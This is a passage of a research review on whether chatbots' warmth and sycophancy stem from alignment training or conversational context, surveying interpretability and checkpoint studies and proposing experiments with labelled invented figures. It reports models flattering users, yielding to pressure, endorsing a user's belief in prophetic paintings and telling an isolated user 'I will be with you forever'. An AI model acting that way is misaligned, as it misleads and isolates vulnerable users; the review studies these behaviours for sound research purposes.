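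Studies disagree on whether the profile has to fit the user's message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models by placing a one-paragraph profile directly before a message written for that persona. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. By contrast, *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) classes only 5.5% of sycophantic cases as specific to particular profiles, meaning at most a quarter of the personas triggered sycophancy on the same question, while most cases occurred with most personas. Kelley and Riedl's random profiles also raised validation. A model may therefore become more validating whenever it has a person to address, but need relevant details before it endorses a doubtful claim.

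### Does a longer conversation mean more relational language?

Records of real conversations can't easily show whether relational language builds up over a conversation, because relational language may itself make conversations longer. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. Long conversations would therefore contain more affection even if length had no effect on the chatbot.

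Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effects of length and content separately by giving models about 32,000 tokens of earlier conversation. Inappropriate agreement fell by 1.45 points when this consisted of science, mathematics and coding questions, but rose by 1.70 to 2.55 points when it included personal conversation, even from a different persona. Length can also weaken the effect of memory. Inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 points when the memory profile came directly before the user's message, but by only 2.42 points in total when the technical conversation came between them.

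The researchers wrote these histories in advance, so the models couldn't react to their own replies. But Chen's models did write their own replies, and their stance levelled off after about six turns. Both results suggest that length alone doesn't make a conversation steadily more relational.

Continued pressure from the user, by contrast, can make a model give up its position. When Kelley and Riedl had one copy of Qwen3 235B argue against another for ten rounds, the defending copy became more likely to give way as the rounds went on. Giving it a profile of its opponent made no significant difference, but it gave way more often when the opponent argued from invented personal experience. Each round added a new challenge, so the accumulated arguments, rather than the length of the conversation, could explain the change. Long emotional conversations can also move a model away from its usual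 assistant character, and researchers have tracked this drift along the Assistant Axis.

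## What do a model's internal representations say about training and context?

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each layer for every token it processes. The weights and the context both affect these numbers, so researchers can check whether fine-tuning and conversation change the same things inside a model. They often look for a direction, which is a pattern of increases and decreases across the list that goes with a trait such as sycophancy. They test whether a direction affects what the model writes by adding the pattern to the activations or subtracting it, which is called steering.

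### Training as the choice of a character

The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026, describes how training and context could work in the same way. It treats alignment training as selecting and refining one of the many characters a model learned in pretraining. Users mostly deal with this character, called the Assistant.

On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. A developer could therefore make a model warm without rewarding any particular warm phrase.

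In the strictest version of the idea, fine-tuning works like updating probabilities in the light of evidence. Suppose the Assistant starts with a 20% chance of being a supportive character and an 80% chance of being a brisk one. The supportive character explains things patiently in 90% of replies and the brisk one in 30%. After three training examples of patient explanation, the odds are

0.2 × 0.9³ : 0.8 × 0.3³ ≈ 0.146 : 0.022

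which gives the supportive character a probability of about 87%. If that character thanks users in half its replies and the brisk one does so in 5%, thanks will rise from 14% of replies to 44%, even though none of the examples contained any.

The calculation would be the same if the three patient replies came earlier in the conversation instead of in the training data, but only the effect of training would carry over to the next conversation. Marks and colleagues think this strict version is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

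Marks and colleagues support the broader account by citing emotional expressions that developers probably didn't reward. Claude models express distress at repeated harmful requests and joy after completing difficult debugging tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning tends to get worse when it does. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's training that would directly encourage such expressions. They think the expressions probably arise because the model predicts what a human in the Assistant's position would say.

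The argument is weaker for relational language, because Anthropic trains Claude to be warm. Raters might also have rewarded joyful replies indirectly, by preferring them for other reasons. Still, the examples make it plausible that a human-like manner can appear without anyone intending it.

The Assistant character also depends on context. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, it treated the request as a line in a data file and continued the file, with no poem or friendly opening. Training may therefore tie much of a chatbot's manner to the assistant's turn in a chat, which would fit the earlier finding that aligned models don't become friendlier in all kinds of writing.

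The boundary isn't strict, though, since the Assistant's preferences can evidently affect text that the model writes as somebody else. In another test, the user's message described a coin flip that would decide between a harmless task and a harmful one, and the message stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. The base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50% across many versions of this test.

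### What carries over from the base model

Aligned models seem to reuse much of what base models represent. Some of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler components called features. Marks and colleagues cite several studies in which an autoencoder trained on a base model also worked well on the aligned version. They also cite Templeton and others (2024), who found features that respond to sycophancy or sarcasm in human writing. Strengthening one of these features made the Assistant show the same trait.

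Alignment training creates some new features, but they made up less than 1% of the total in one study. They often concern refusals, questions about the model's emotions or the markers used in chat formatting. Training could still have a large effect on tone with few new features. For example, it could make a model much more sympathetic by linking an existing feature for sympathy to the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

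In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) investigated when such traits first appear. They extracted directions, or "persona vectors", for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B. At each checkpoint, the model wrote about a character called Alex who had either the trait or its opposite. Each vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of texts.

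Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Even early vectors could steer the finished, aligned model, although the earliest only roughly resembled their final versions. The pattern was broadly the same in a second model, Apertus 8B.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and that later training "only tunes its volume". But how strongly the persona shows in replies is the main thing to explain about relational language. In the study by Yang and colleagues, OLMo 3 7B validated users' emotions far more often after supervised fine-tuning than before. A direction can exist from the start but have little influence on replies until training strengthens it.

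OLMo 3's three later training stages affected the vectors differently. After supervised fine-tuning, steering towards impoliteness had less effect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute this to the polite example replies. Steering towards sycophancy weakened only after preference training, and the final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, had little further effect. Neither vector is a good measure of warmth, since emotional validation was rare even in the replies used to extract the sycophancy vector.

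Marks and colleagues are unsure how much their account explains. Features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make inheritance look more common than it is. Training could also create a mechanism that belongs to no single persona. A model trained to maximise engagement might learn to switch personas until one engages the user, even if no persona has engagement as a goal. In that case, the Assistant's character wouldn't fully explain why a chatbot was affectionate with a particular user.

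### The Assistant Axis

In January 2026, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, described an internal direction that measures how closely a model is keeping to its usual assistant role. They studied aligned versions of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with five different system prompts per role. A judge model filtered out replies that didn't take on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest. They then calculated

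axis = average for the default Assistant − average for the fully played roles

As a check, they looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant, with the default Assistant near that second end. Its cosine similarity to the axis was above 0.71 in the middle layer. (A value of 1 means that two directions are identical, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.)

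Lu and colleagues tested whether base models already had this axis by steering the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B with the axes from their aligned versions. The base models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". With steering towards the Assistant end, the completions more often mentioned supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist and consultant, and traits such as friendly and kind. The Assistant role therefore seems to build on helpful human characters from pretraining. However, Gemma's completions also mentioned being outgoing or enthusiastic less often, so the role isn't uniformly warmer.

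The researchers then tracked the aligned models' positions on the axis during conversations with simulated users. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their default when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of AI's own nature. The same pattern appeared in all three models and with three different models playing the user.

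The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis. Practical questions and requests for well-defined tasks kept the models in the assistant role, while emotional disclosures moved them away from it. The latest message reflects the conversation so far, so this result fits the earlier evidence that a stance can persist across turns. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant persona.

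The axis measures the assistant role, not relational language. A model can be affectionate far from the Assistant end, as Qwen was when it told an increasingly isolated user, "I will be with you forever". When Lu and colleagues replayed that conversation while preventing the activations from moving too far from the Assistant end, Qwen still offered emotional support but also encouraged contact with other people.

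The traits closest to the default Assistant also differ between models, and include calm and methodical for Gemma but patient, diplomatic and supportive for Llama. Another direction in Qwen might be more relevant to tone, because it runs from caregivers and counsellors to hackers and spies. Lu and colleagues tentatively describe it as empathetic to blunt, but they didn't test this by steering the model along it.

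All three models are smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the users were simulated, so the drift may look different in a product such as ChatGPT or Claude.

### Emotion vectors before and after training

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, come closer to measuring warmth. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, without naming the emotion. They then averaged the model's activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. The resulting vectors represent concepts such as "loving" and "gloomy", but don't show that the model feels anything.

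One test used eight messages, including complaints, risky plans, a remark about a boring sales report and a fact about ancient honey. For all eight, the "loving" vector was much more active at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply, than at the end of the user's message. Activity at that colon also predicted the emotional content of the reply better than activity at the end of the message did (correlations of 0.87 versus 0.59).

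The model seems to default to warmth in the assistant's turn, even when the user's message isn't emotional. But this test covered only the aligned model, so the default could come from pretraining. The vector's activity also doesn't measure how many relational phrases a reply contains. For example, the reply to the person with the boring report began "I think boring reports are still worth doing well!", which is cheerful but not particularly loving.

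In a separate test, Sofroniew and colleagues measured all the vectors at the same colon in both the base and aligned versions. The two versions had similar patterns of activity, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. Training mostly increased activity in vectors such as "reflective", "brooding" and "gloomy" and reduced it in ones such as "playful" and "enthusiastic". If alignment training had simply made Claude more effusive, the changes would probably have gone the other way.

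One prompt came from a user who had stopped talking to most people and preferred the chatbot. The "loving" and "empathetic" vectors were highly active in both the base model and the aligned model. The base model's reply began "I understand how meaningful our connection is to you", while the aligned model's began "I need to be honest with you". The base model used more relational language here, but it may have learned to do so from earlier chatbots. When asked about being retired, the base model described itself as an assistant that Anthropic had created to be "helpful, harmless, and honest".

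Training produced much the same pattern of changes on neutral and challenging prompts, with a correlation of 0.90. Sofroniew and colleagues take this to mean that training changes the model's emotional representations in a way that doesn't depend on context. But correlation doesn't measure differences in the overall size of the changes. If training had changed every vector twice as much on challenging prompts, the correlation would have been 1 despite a large interaction between training and prompt type. The actual changes were somewhat larger on challenging prompts.

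Steering Sonnet by adding the "loving" vector made it more sycophantic, and subtracting the vector made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future. Sonnet normally disagreed politely, but with the vector added it encouraged the belief. Similarly, Ibrahim and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to be warmer also made them agree more with users' mistakes.

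### Do prompts and training move the same directions?

The most direct evidence that training and context act through a shared mechanism comes from *Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others, 2025). Marks and colleagues report that the study found internal directions for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts, which system prompts, examples in the context and training data could all strengthen or weaken. Fine-tuning a model on flattering replies could therefore increase sycophancy through the same internal change as putting such replies in its context.

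This result may not extend to all relational language, because a model can represent different kinds of friendliness along different directions. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, separated praise from agreement with false claims. They used arithmetic and factual questions in which the user's claim was either right or wrong, and added phrases such as "That was such an insightful question" to some replies. The direction for praise was almost perpendicular to the directions for agreement, with a cosine similarity below 0.2. Steering Qwen3 30B towards praise made it praise users much more often but hardly changed how often it agreed with them.

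The link between the "loving" vector and sycophancy doesn't necessarily conflict with this. A loving manner could make a model less likely to contradict someone, while a stock compliment might not. The models and questions also differed.

A single behaviour may have more than one internal cause. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compares sycophancy induced by a persona with sycophancy induced by the situation, and finds that their directions in the model's internal representations overlap but aren't identical. Classifiers trained on one kind transferred poorly to the other, but removing a constant shift associated with the persona raised their accuracy to 81.7%.

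Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, tested empathy more directly in three aligned models with seven or eight billion parameters. They used replies from online peer support to find separate directions for acknowledging emotions, interpreting someone's situation and inviting them to say more. Steering along each direction raised the matching score but often changed the others. For example, steering towards inviting someone to say more reduced emotional acknowledgement in all three models.

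The researchers then gave the models short system prompts such as "You are a cynical person". In Llama 3.1 8B, this one lowered emotional acknowledgement by 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 2. To see whether such prompts worked through the three empathy directions, Ha and colleagues calculated

share = (size of the shift along the three directions)² / (size of the whole shift)²

where the shift is the change in activations that the prompt caused. The average share was only about 3%. This is less damning than it sounds, since a persona prompt changes many things besides empathy. Llama's activations at each layer contain 4,096 numbers, so three random directions would account for only about 0.07% of a random shift.

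The comparison with steering is stronger evidence against a shared mechanism. In Llama and Mistral, steering changed the acknowledgement score and the activations along the matching direction together. Persona prompts could change the score a lot while moving the activations much less along that direction, so the prompts must have worked partly in other ways. Ha and colleagues didn't fine-tune the models, so their results don't show whether training for empathy would use the directions they found or the ones the prompts used.

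The evidence on warmth is incomplete. The emotion vectors show how alignment training changed Claude, and the empathy directions show how prompts changed three other models. Neither study compared a warm prompt with warm fine-tuning in the same model, though Ibrahim and colleagues made that comparison for accuracy.

### Why a shared mechanism would not settle the question

If researchers found a single direction that controlled relational language, and prompts, distressed users and alignment training all shifted a model's activations along it, this would show that context and training can work through the same mechanism. It would not show how much each contributes, so the question of which matters more would remain open.

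For example, let *z* be a model's position along this direction, and let the share of replies with relational language be

1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

The base model starts at −2 when the request is neutral. The table compares two cases in which training and user distress together add 4.

| Model and conversation | Training adds 3, distress adds 1 | Training adds 1, distress adds 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, neutral request | 12% | 12% |
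| Base model, distressed user | 27% | 73% |
| Aligned model, neutral request | 73% | 27% |
| Aligned model, distressed user | 88% | 88% |

The mechanism and the aligned model's behaviour with a distressed user are the same in both cases, but training has three times as much influence as distress in the first case and a third as much in the second.

Measuring the direction would reveal these shifts, but we would still need to count relational language in the replies, because equal shifts can change the replies by different amounts. If training added 5 and distress added 1, distress would move both models equally far along the direction. But it would raise the share of relational replies by 15 percentage points in the base model and only 3 in the aligned model, which would already use relational language in 95% of its replies to neutral requests.

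## Which experiments could separate the effect of context from that of training?

To separate the effects of context and training, researchers need to vary each independently and count the relational language in the replies. The simplest way is a crossed design, in which checkpoints from different stages of one model's training respond to the same conversations. Comparing replies across conversations at one checkpoint measures the effect of context, and comparing replies across checkpoints on one conversation measures the effect of training.

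### The crossed design

The experiment needs a family of models with a released checkpoint from every training stage. Yang and colleagues tested three such families. OLMo 3 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, has base, supervised fine-tuning and preference-training checkpoints, plus a final version that also went through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Tülu 3 8B has the same stages but starts from Llama 3.1 8B, whose pretraining text Meta hasn't published. SmolLM3 3B, from Hugging Face, also has intermediate checkpoints, but its developers made the final version by merging the preference-trained checkpoint with another.

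The final version of a model is worth testing separately. Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3's largest increase in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 percentage points, came after preference training had ended.

The researchers would then write pairs of messages that ask for the same help but differ in emotional content. For example, a user who wants an email cancelling a gym membership might explain either that they are moving to another city or that their husband, who used to go with them, has died. The two explanations should be about the same length. A third version could mention a death that hasn't affected the user, perhaps in the plot of a novel they are writing.

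Yao and colleagues used a similar control in their multiple-choice tests of sycophancy. Telling a model only that "One of the listed options is B" shifted it towards B at least half as much as a professor saying that B was the answer. Without such a control, researchers might mistake a reaction to the word "died" for a reaction to the user's grief.

The experiment would give every checkpoint each message both on its own and after a few earlier turns. Those turns, including the assistant's replies, should be word-for-word the same for every checkpoint. Blevins and colleagues compared base and aligned models on the same human dialogues but left each model's own replies in the conversation, so after its first reply, each model was responding to a slightly different conversation.

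In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) avoided this problem by writing the assistant's first answer themselves. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of open models. In each test, a user describes something they did, such as giving peanut cookies to a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and the prewritten answer calls it either wrong or acceptable. The user then disagrees, asks whether the assistant is sure, or makes a neutral remark.

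At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B had a 46% probability of abandoning the planted verdict even after the neutral remark, which didn't challenge it. A study of tone needs a similar baseline, because a base model may write something warm after almost any message.

All checkpoints should also receive the conversations in the same format, such as plain "User" and "Assistant" labels. Each checkpoint would generate several replies to each conversation, with the same sampling settings. People or judge models would then label the replies without being told which checkpoint produced them or which version of the message they answered.

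### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures below are invented. They give the share of replies that contain relational language.

| | Neutral message | Emotional message | Effect of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 20% | +18 points |
| Aligned model | 29% | 83% | +54 points |
| Effect of training | +27 points | +63 points | |

The base model's 20% for emotional messages supports the context explanation, and the aligned model's 29% for neutral messages supports the training explanation. Context appears to have three times the effect in the aligned model that it has in the base model, an interaction effect of 36 points.

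That conclusion depends on measuring the change in percentage points. An alternative is to use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a rate of 2% has log-odds of about −3.9. In the example, an emotional message raises the log-odds by about 2.5 in both models, from −3.9 to −1.4 in the base model and from −0.9 to 1.6 in the aligned model. Training adds about 3.0 whichever message the user sends, so the interaction effect is almost zero on this scale.

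Both descriptions are correct. Percentage points are closer to what users would notice, because they measure how many more replies contain sympathy or thanks. Log-odds are more useful for testing whether the model's sensitivity to context has changed, because a percentage can't fall much further when it is near 0 or rise much further when it is near 100. Huang and Cai use log-odds for this reason when they compare how strongly pressure affects different questions. The example also fits the reward formula described earlier, in which a fixed reward gap multiplies the odds by the same factor in every context, about 20 here.

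The share of the change due to each cause is also ambiguous. The rate for the aligned model with an emotional message is 81 points higher than the rate for the base model with a neutral one. There are two ways to get from one to the other:

- Change the message first, which adds 18 points, and then train the model, which adds 63.
- Train the model first, which adds 27 points, and then change the message, which adds 54.

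Training accounts for 78% of the total if we count it after context, but only 33% if we count it first. Averaging over the two orders gives 36 points to context and 45 to training. These averages, which economists call Shapley values, always add up to the total, but they are only a convention for dividing it. Training doesn't add 45 points in either kind of conversation, so a study that reports all four rates is more useful than one that gives a single share for each cause.

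Estimating log-odds also requires more data when a rate is very low. With 500 separate messages in each of the four conditions, the 95% margin of error on the 36-point interaction would be about 6 points. On the log-odds scale, the margin would be about 0.7, which is large compared with effects of 2.5 and 3.0. Most of that uncertainty comes from the base model with neutral messages, where only 10 of the 500 replies would be relational.

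### Partial versions of the design

Researchers have already run parts of this design, mostly to study sycophancy. Yang and colleagues tested every checkpoint on both general requests for advice and posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, so their results allow a rough version of the same calculation for emotional validation. Validation was more common in replies to the advice requests, and the table gives the difference, counting only coherent replies.

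| Model | Base model, in points | Final model, in points | Base model, in log-odds | Final model, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 22.5 | 21.5 | 1.25 | 0.95 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 27.5 | 5.9 | 1.30 | 0.48 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 25.9 | 7.4 | 1.27 | 0.30 |

In OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the kind of message mattered much less after training, whether measured in percentage points or log-odds. The result for SmolLM3 is less clear, because the difference hardly changed in percentage points but shrank by about a quarter in log-odds. We would expect these results if alignment training made validation closer to a default for personal questions. But the two sets of messages differ in much more than emotion, and neither contains neutral requests, such as help with a spreadsheet, so the figures don't show whether the default extends to them.

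*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tests models at different training stages, each with small changes in the user's wording. One measure is how much sycophancy increases when the user states a stance. For Tülu 3 8B, this effect was +2 in the base model, +20 after supervised fine-tuning and +24 after preference training. For OLMo 3 7B, it was −1, +13 and +18. But for the larger OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect was already +19 in the base model, stayed there after supervised fine-tuning and rose to +42 after preference training.

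Training can evidently change how strongly a model responds to context, and the stage at which this happens differs between models. But the comparison has two weaknesses. The base version of Tülu 3 answered only 51% of the time. The format also changed along with the training, because base models received plain text and the later checkpoints received a chat message.

Averages can also hide differences between models. Huang and Cai found that models trained from the same base yielded to pressure from users on different questions. They tried to predict the questions on which pressure would most affect the final Tülu 3 8B, after accounting for how it answered without pressure. Results from its own preference-trained checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, compared with 19% for results from a model trained differently from the same base.

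Two checkpoints could use relational language equally often but in different contexts. For example, each might offer sympathy in 40% of its replies, one mainly to grieving users and the other mainly to users asking about gym memberships. Researchers should therefore compare how checkpoints reply to each message, as well as their average rates.

### Swapping histories between models

The core design gives every checkpoint the same history, so it doesn't measure how a model's own earlier replies affect its later ones. To measure this, researchers could have a base model and its aligned version each answer the same series of user messages, and then have each model continue the other's conversation.

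If both the base model and the aligned model reply warmly after a warm history and plainly after a plain one, this favours the context explanation. If the aligned model replies warmly and the base model plainly whatever the history, this favours the training explanation.

Suppose the results are mixed, and the base model uses relational language in 20% of replies after its own history and 50% after the aligned model's. The aligned model does so in 60% of replies after the base model's history and 80% after its own. Switching from the base model's history to the aligned model's therefore adds 30 points in the base model and 20 in the aligned one. This increase is an effect of context on the next reply, but it is also an indirect effect of training, because alignment training influenced the replies in the aligned model's history.

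Li and colleagues edited a chatbot's earlier replies and replayed the user's messages, a method that could work for this test. In one experiment, they replaced a single reply and had the model rewrite all its later ones. Of 237 conversations, 63.7% contained at least one reply whose replacement improved the final answer.

The researchers had picked conversations that had gone badly, so rerunning them might have been enough to produce better answers. To check, they replayed some of Qwen3 14B's conversations unedited and found that editing helped more than rerunning did. A study of tone should include the same check, because a model's warmth can also vary by chance between runs.

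Another drawback of replaying old messages is that the user can't react to the new replies. If researchers replace a warm reply with a curt one and the user then thanks the chatbot for its kindness, the conversation no longer makes sense. Researchers could reduce this problem by writing user messages that make sense after either reply. They could also write the warm and curt replies themselves, with the same advice in both, so that only the tone of the history changes.

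### Fixing the first words

Alignment training has its largest effect near the start of a reply, and those first words then influence the rest. To separate the influence of the first words from that of training, researchers can make models with and without alignment training begin with the same words and judge only what follows. Both models could begin some replies with "I'm so sorry" and others with "Here is a draft".

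If both models continue warmly after the sympathetic opening and plainly after the practical one, that would favour context as the explanation, at least for the rest of the reply. It would also suggest that training matters mainly because it changes how replies begin. If the aligned model reassures the user even after "Here is a draft", and the base model doesn't, that would suggest training has a broader effect.

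The openings have to be equally good at getting the base model to answer. Lin and colleagues report that a base model can answer fluently when its reply starts with "Thank you for asking! The". Such an opening makes the tone polite, but it also signals that an answer comes next. If the practical opening signaled this less clearly, the base model might ramble, and its lack of warmth would be hard to interpret.

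Researchers could also leave the opening free and measure the probability each model assigns to phrases such as "Thank you" and "I'm sorry to hear". This requires no judge, and it works even when the base model would go on to write nonsense. They would need to check the probabilities against actual replies, as Yao and colleagues did for multiple-choice letters. In that study, for every model except two base models, the most probable letter matched the one the model wrote in at least 98.5% of cases. Relational openings are much more varied than letters, so any list of them would miss some.

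### Removing relational phrases from the examples

A base model and its aligned version differ in everything the model learned during alignment, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of relational phrases in the training examples. To test that effect, researchers could fine-tune two copies of a base model, one on the original example replies and the other on the same replies with thanks, praise and reassurance removed.

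If the two models are equally relational, the phrases in the examples weren't necessary. The model probably learned them in pretraining and began using them once it had learned to answer users, which favours the context explanation. If the copy trained on plain replies is much less relational with all users, the examples are the more likely source. If that copy is plain with neutral requests but still consoles grieving users, that would suggest that the habit comes from the examples and the response to distress comes from pretraining. Ibrahim and colleagues' cold fine-tuning doesn't test this, because they started from models that were already aligned.

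Removing the phrases without changing anything else is difficult. *PersonaFactory* (2026) tests two ways to restyle the assistant's side of a dataset. When a model wrote new replies with instructions about style, 79.5% adopted the style, compared with 25.7% without the instructions, but the share that passed a basic quality check fell from 82.2% to 77.4%. Rewritten versions of the existing replies preserved the content better but adopted the style less often. In this second method, 35% of turns kept their original wording because the rewrite had lost a passage it was supposed to preserve.

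Style instructions can also interfere with other instructions. In a separate test, models followed a formatting rule, such as a limit of three sentences, 86% of the time without a style instruction and 58% when one came after the rule. A model should also rewrite the examples that keep their relational phrases, so that both sets go through the same process.

An easier option is to compare models fine-tuned on existing collections of examples. Researchers could use the Pythia models that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned, some on Dolly, whose replies people wrote, and others on ShareGPT, whose replies came from ChatGPT. If the ShareGPT versions used much more relational language, imitation of an existing chatbot would be a likely reason, although the two collections also differ in topic and length.

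In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, and fine-tuned each on its own examples and on the other's. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a later estimate. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same examples.

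A similar result for relational language would suggest that pretraining matters more than the choice of fine-tuning examples. If models fine-tuned on the same examples had the same tone despite different pretraining, that would favour the fine-tuning explanation. Tone could easily behave differently from cognitive biases, since Ibrahim and colleagues needed fewer than 4,000 replies to make five models warmer.

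Itzhak and colleagues also repeated each fine-tuning run three times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. Repeating runs matters in any retraining experiment because if two runs on identical data differ by 10 points in relational language, a 10-point difference between two datasets could come from the seed alone.

### Neutralising the reward

Preference training needs a separate test, in which researchers stop relational language from affecting the reward. They could write versions of the same replies with and without relational phrases, measure the average difference in reward, and subtract that difference from the reward for every relational reply. They would then train two copies of the same fine-tuned checkpoint, one with the original reward and one with the adjusted one.

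If relational language increases only with the original reward, the reward for such language probably caused the increase. If it increases equally with both, the phrases may tend to accompany something else that scores well, such as detailed advice. If it doesn't increase with either, preference training isn't the source, so it must be context or an earlier stage of training. Equalising the average reward might not be enough, though, because strong optimisation favours the few replies with the highest rewards.

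DPO allows a more exact adjustment for the opening of a reply. It trains the model to increase the quantity

β × [ log( P₁(A) / P₀(A) ) − log( P₁(B) / P₀(B) ) ]

where A is the preferred reply, B is the rejected one, and P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities before and after training. Suppose researchers give both replies the same opening, *o*, so that they differ only in the text that follows. The probability of each reply is the probability of *o* multiplied by the probability of the rest. The opening therefore contributes log(P₁(*o*)/P₀(*o*)) to both halves of the expression and cancels out. Training then has no direct reason to make that opening more or less common.

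Indirect effects could remain. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that preference training can make a model more sycophantic even when the training data contain no obvious sycophancy. The researchers asked OLMo 3 7B factual questions and then told it that its correct answers were wrong. The model gave up 12% of those answers after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training with DPO. Yet only 11 of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those 11 contained sycophantic agreement.

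Much of the effect came from pairs in which a large model, Qwen3 32B, wrote the preferred reply and a small one, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote the rejected reply. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one on the same test. Training only on these pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels lowered it to 0.6%. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies had less than half the effect of DPO, so the contrast between the two replies mattered. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did little to reduce sycophancy.

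Swapping labels could be a better test than deleting phrases. Researchers could take pairs of replies, one from a warm model and one from a brisk model, and train one copy of a chatbot to prefer the warm replies and another to prefer the brisk ones. If the preference data control the tone, the two copies should move in opposite directions. If both end up equally warm, the warmth probably comes from something else. But relational phrases are easier to see than a tendency to give in, so deleting them might work better than it did for sycophancy.

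The choice of test also affects how important preference training appears to be. Yang and colleagues tested the same OLMo 3 checkpoints and found that DPO raised the rate of abandoned correct answers only from 60.5% to 63.8%. The high starting rate doesn't explain the smaller increase, because DPO raised the log-odds by about 0.14 in their test and 1.24 in Blank and colleagues'. Yang and colleagues' simulated users always proposed a specific wrong answer, sometimes with an invented citation, and the two tests also used different questions. A study of relational language should likewise try several kinds of emotional message before concluding that one stage of training has little effect.

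### Changing only the chat formatting

Researchers can keep the wording of a conversation fixed and change only the speaker labels. They might use the aligned model's own chat markers, plain "User" and "Assistant", or ordinary names such as "Maria" and "Tom".

If an aligned model offers thanks and reassurance only when the chat markers are present, fine-tuning has probably tied this language to the assistant's turn. If the base model offers them under every kind of label, conversational context alone is enough to produce them. A base model that is warmer when its turns are labelled "Assistant" than when they are labelled "Tom" might have learned this from chatbot transcripts, but it could also have learned it from polite shop assistants in stories and scripts.

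For sycophancy, Yao and colleagues tested every checkpoint in both plain and chat formats. They found that the chat template neither created nor removed the behaviour, though it changed some details, such as how firmly certain models held their answers. Base models can have trouble with a chat format they haven't learned. The base version of OLMo 2 stopped answering with a letter in the second turn, so the researchers excluded it from that comparison. If a base model's reply in this format lacks socially attentive language, the reason may simply be that the model hasn't understood the chat markers.

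### Chatbot text in the base model

A recent base model is a questionable baseline because its pretraining text probably includes chatbot output. Developers also often add instructions paired with answers during mid-training, a late stage of pretraining that uses a smaller, higher-quality mix of data.

Huang and Cai found that, at the end of OLMo 3 7B's first pretraining stage, a user's disagreement raised the probability that the model would abandon a planted verdict by 0.24 compared with a neutral remark. After 2,000 steps of mid-training with data that included instructions, the effect grew to 0.59. The released base model comes after mid-training, so a comparison that starts there would count this change as part of the base model's natural behaviour.

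Instruction data don't always have this effect. Apertus 8B's pretraining mix also includes them, but the model's score stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 throughout pretraining, then rose from 0.10 to 0.27 with supervised fine-tuning.

Contamination of the pretraining data with chatbot text would make context look more important than it is. In the invented example, the base model used relational language in 20% of replies to emotional messages. If it would have done so in only 10% without that text, then 10 of the 18 points credited to context would come from the alignment training of earlier chatbots.

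One precaution is to include a checkpoint from before mid-training. Another is to test older base models, such as davinci-002, which Milička and colleagues used, or Pythia, whose training data, the Pile, predates ChatGPT. But these models are much weaker than current ones, so they may fail to comfort a user because they don't follow the conversation.

A more direct experiment would repeat mid-training from the same early checkpoint, with and without chatbot transcripts. If the base model becomes less relational without the transcripts, part of its relational language comes from earlier chatbots. If nothing changes, human writing is a more likely source, although the earlier pretraining text could also contain chatbot output. The OLMo 3 data are public, so outsiders could run this experiment, but it would cost far more than fine-tuning.

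### Unusable replies, length and judges

If researchers leave out sample conversations to avoid priming the base model's tone, they may have to discard most of its replies.

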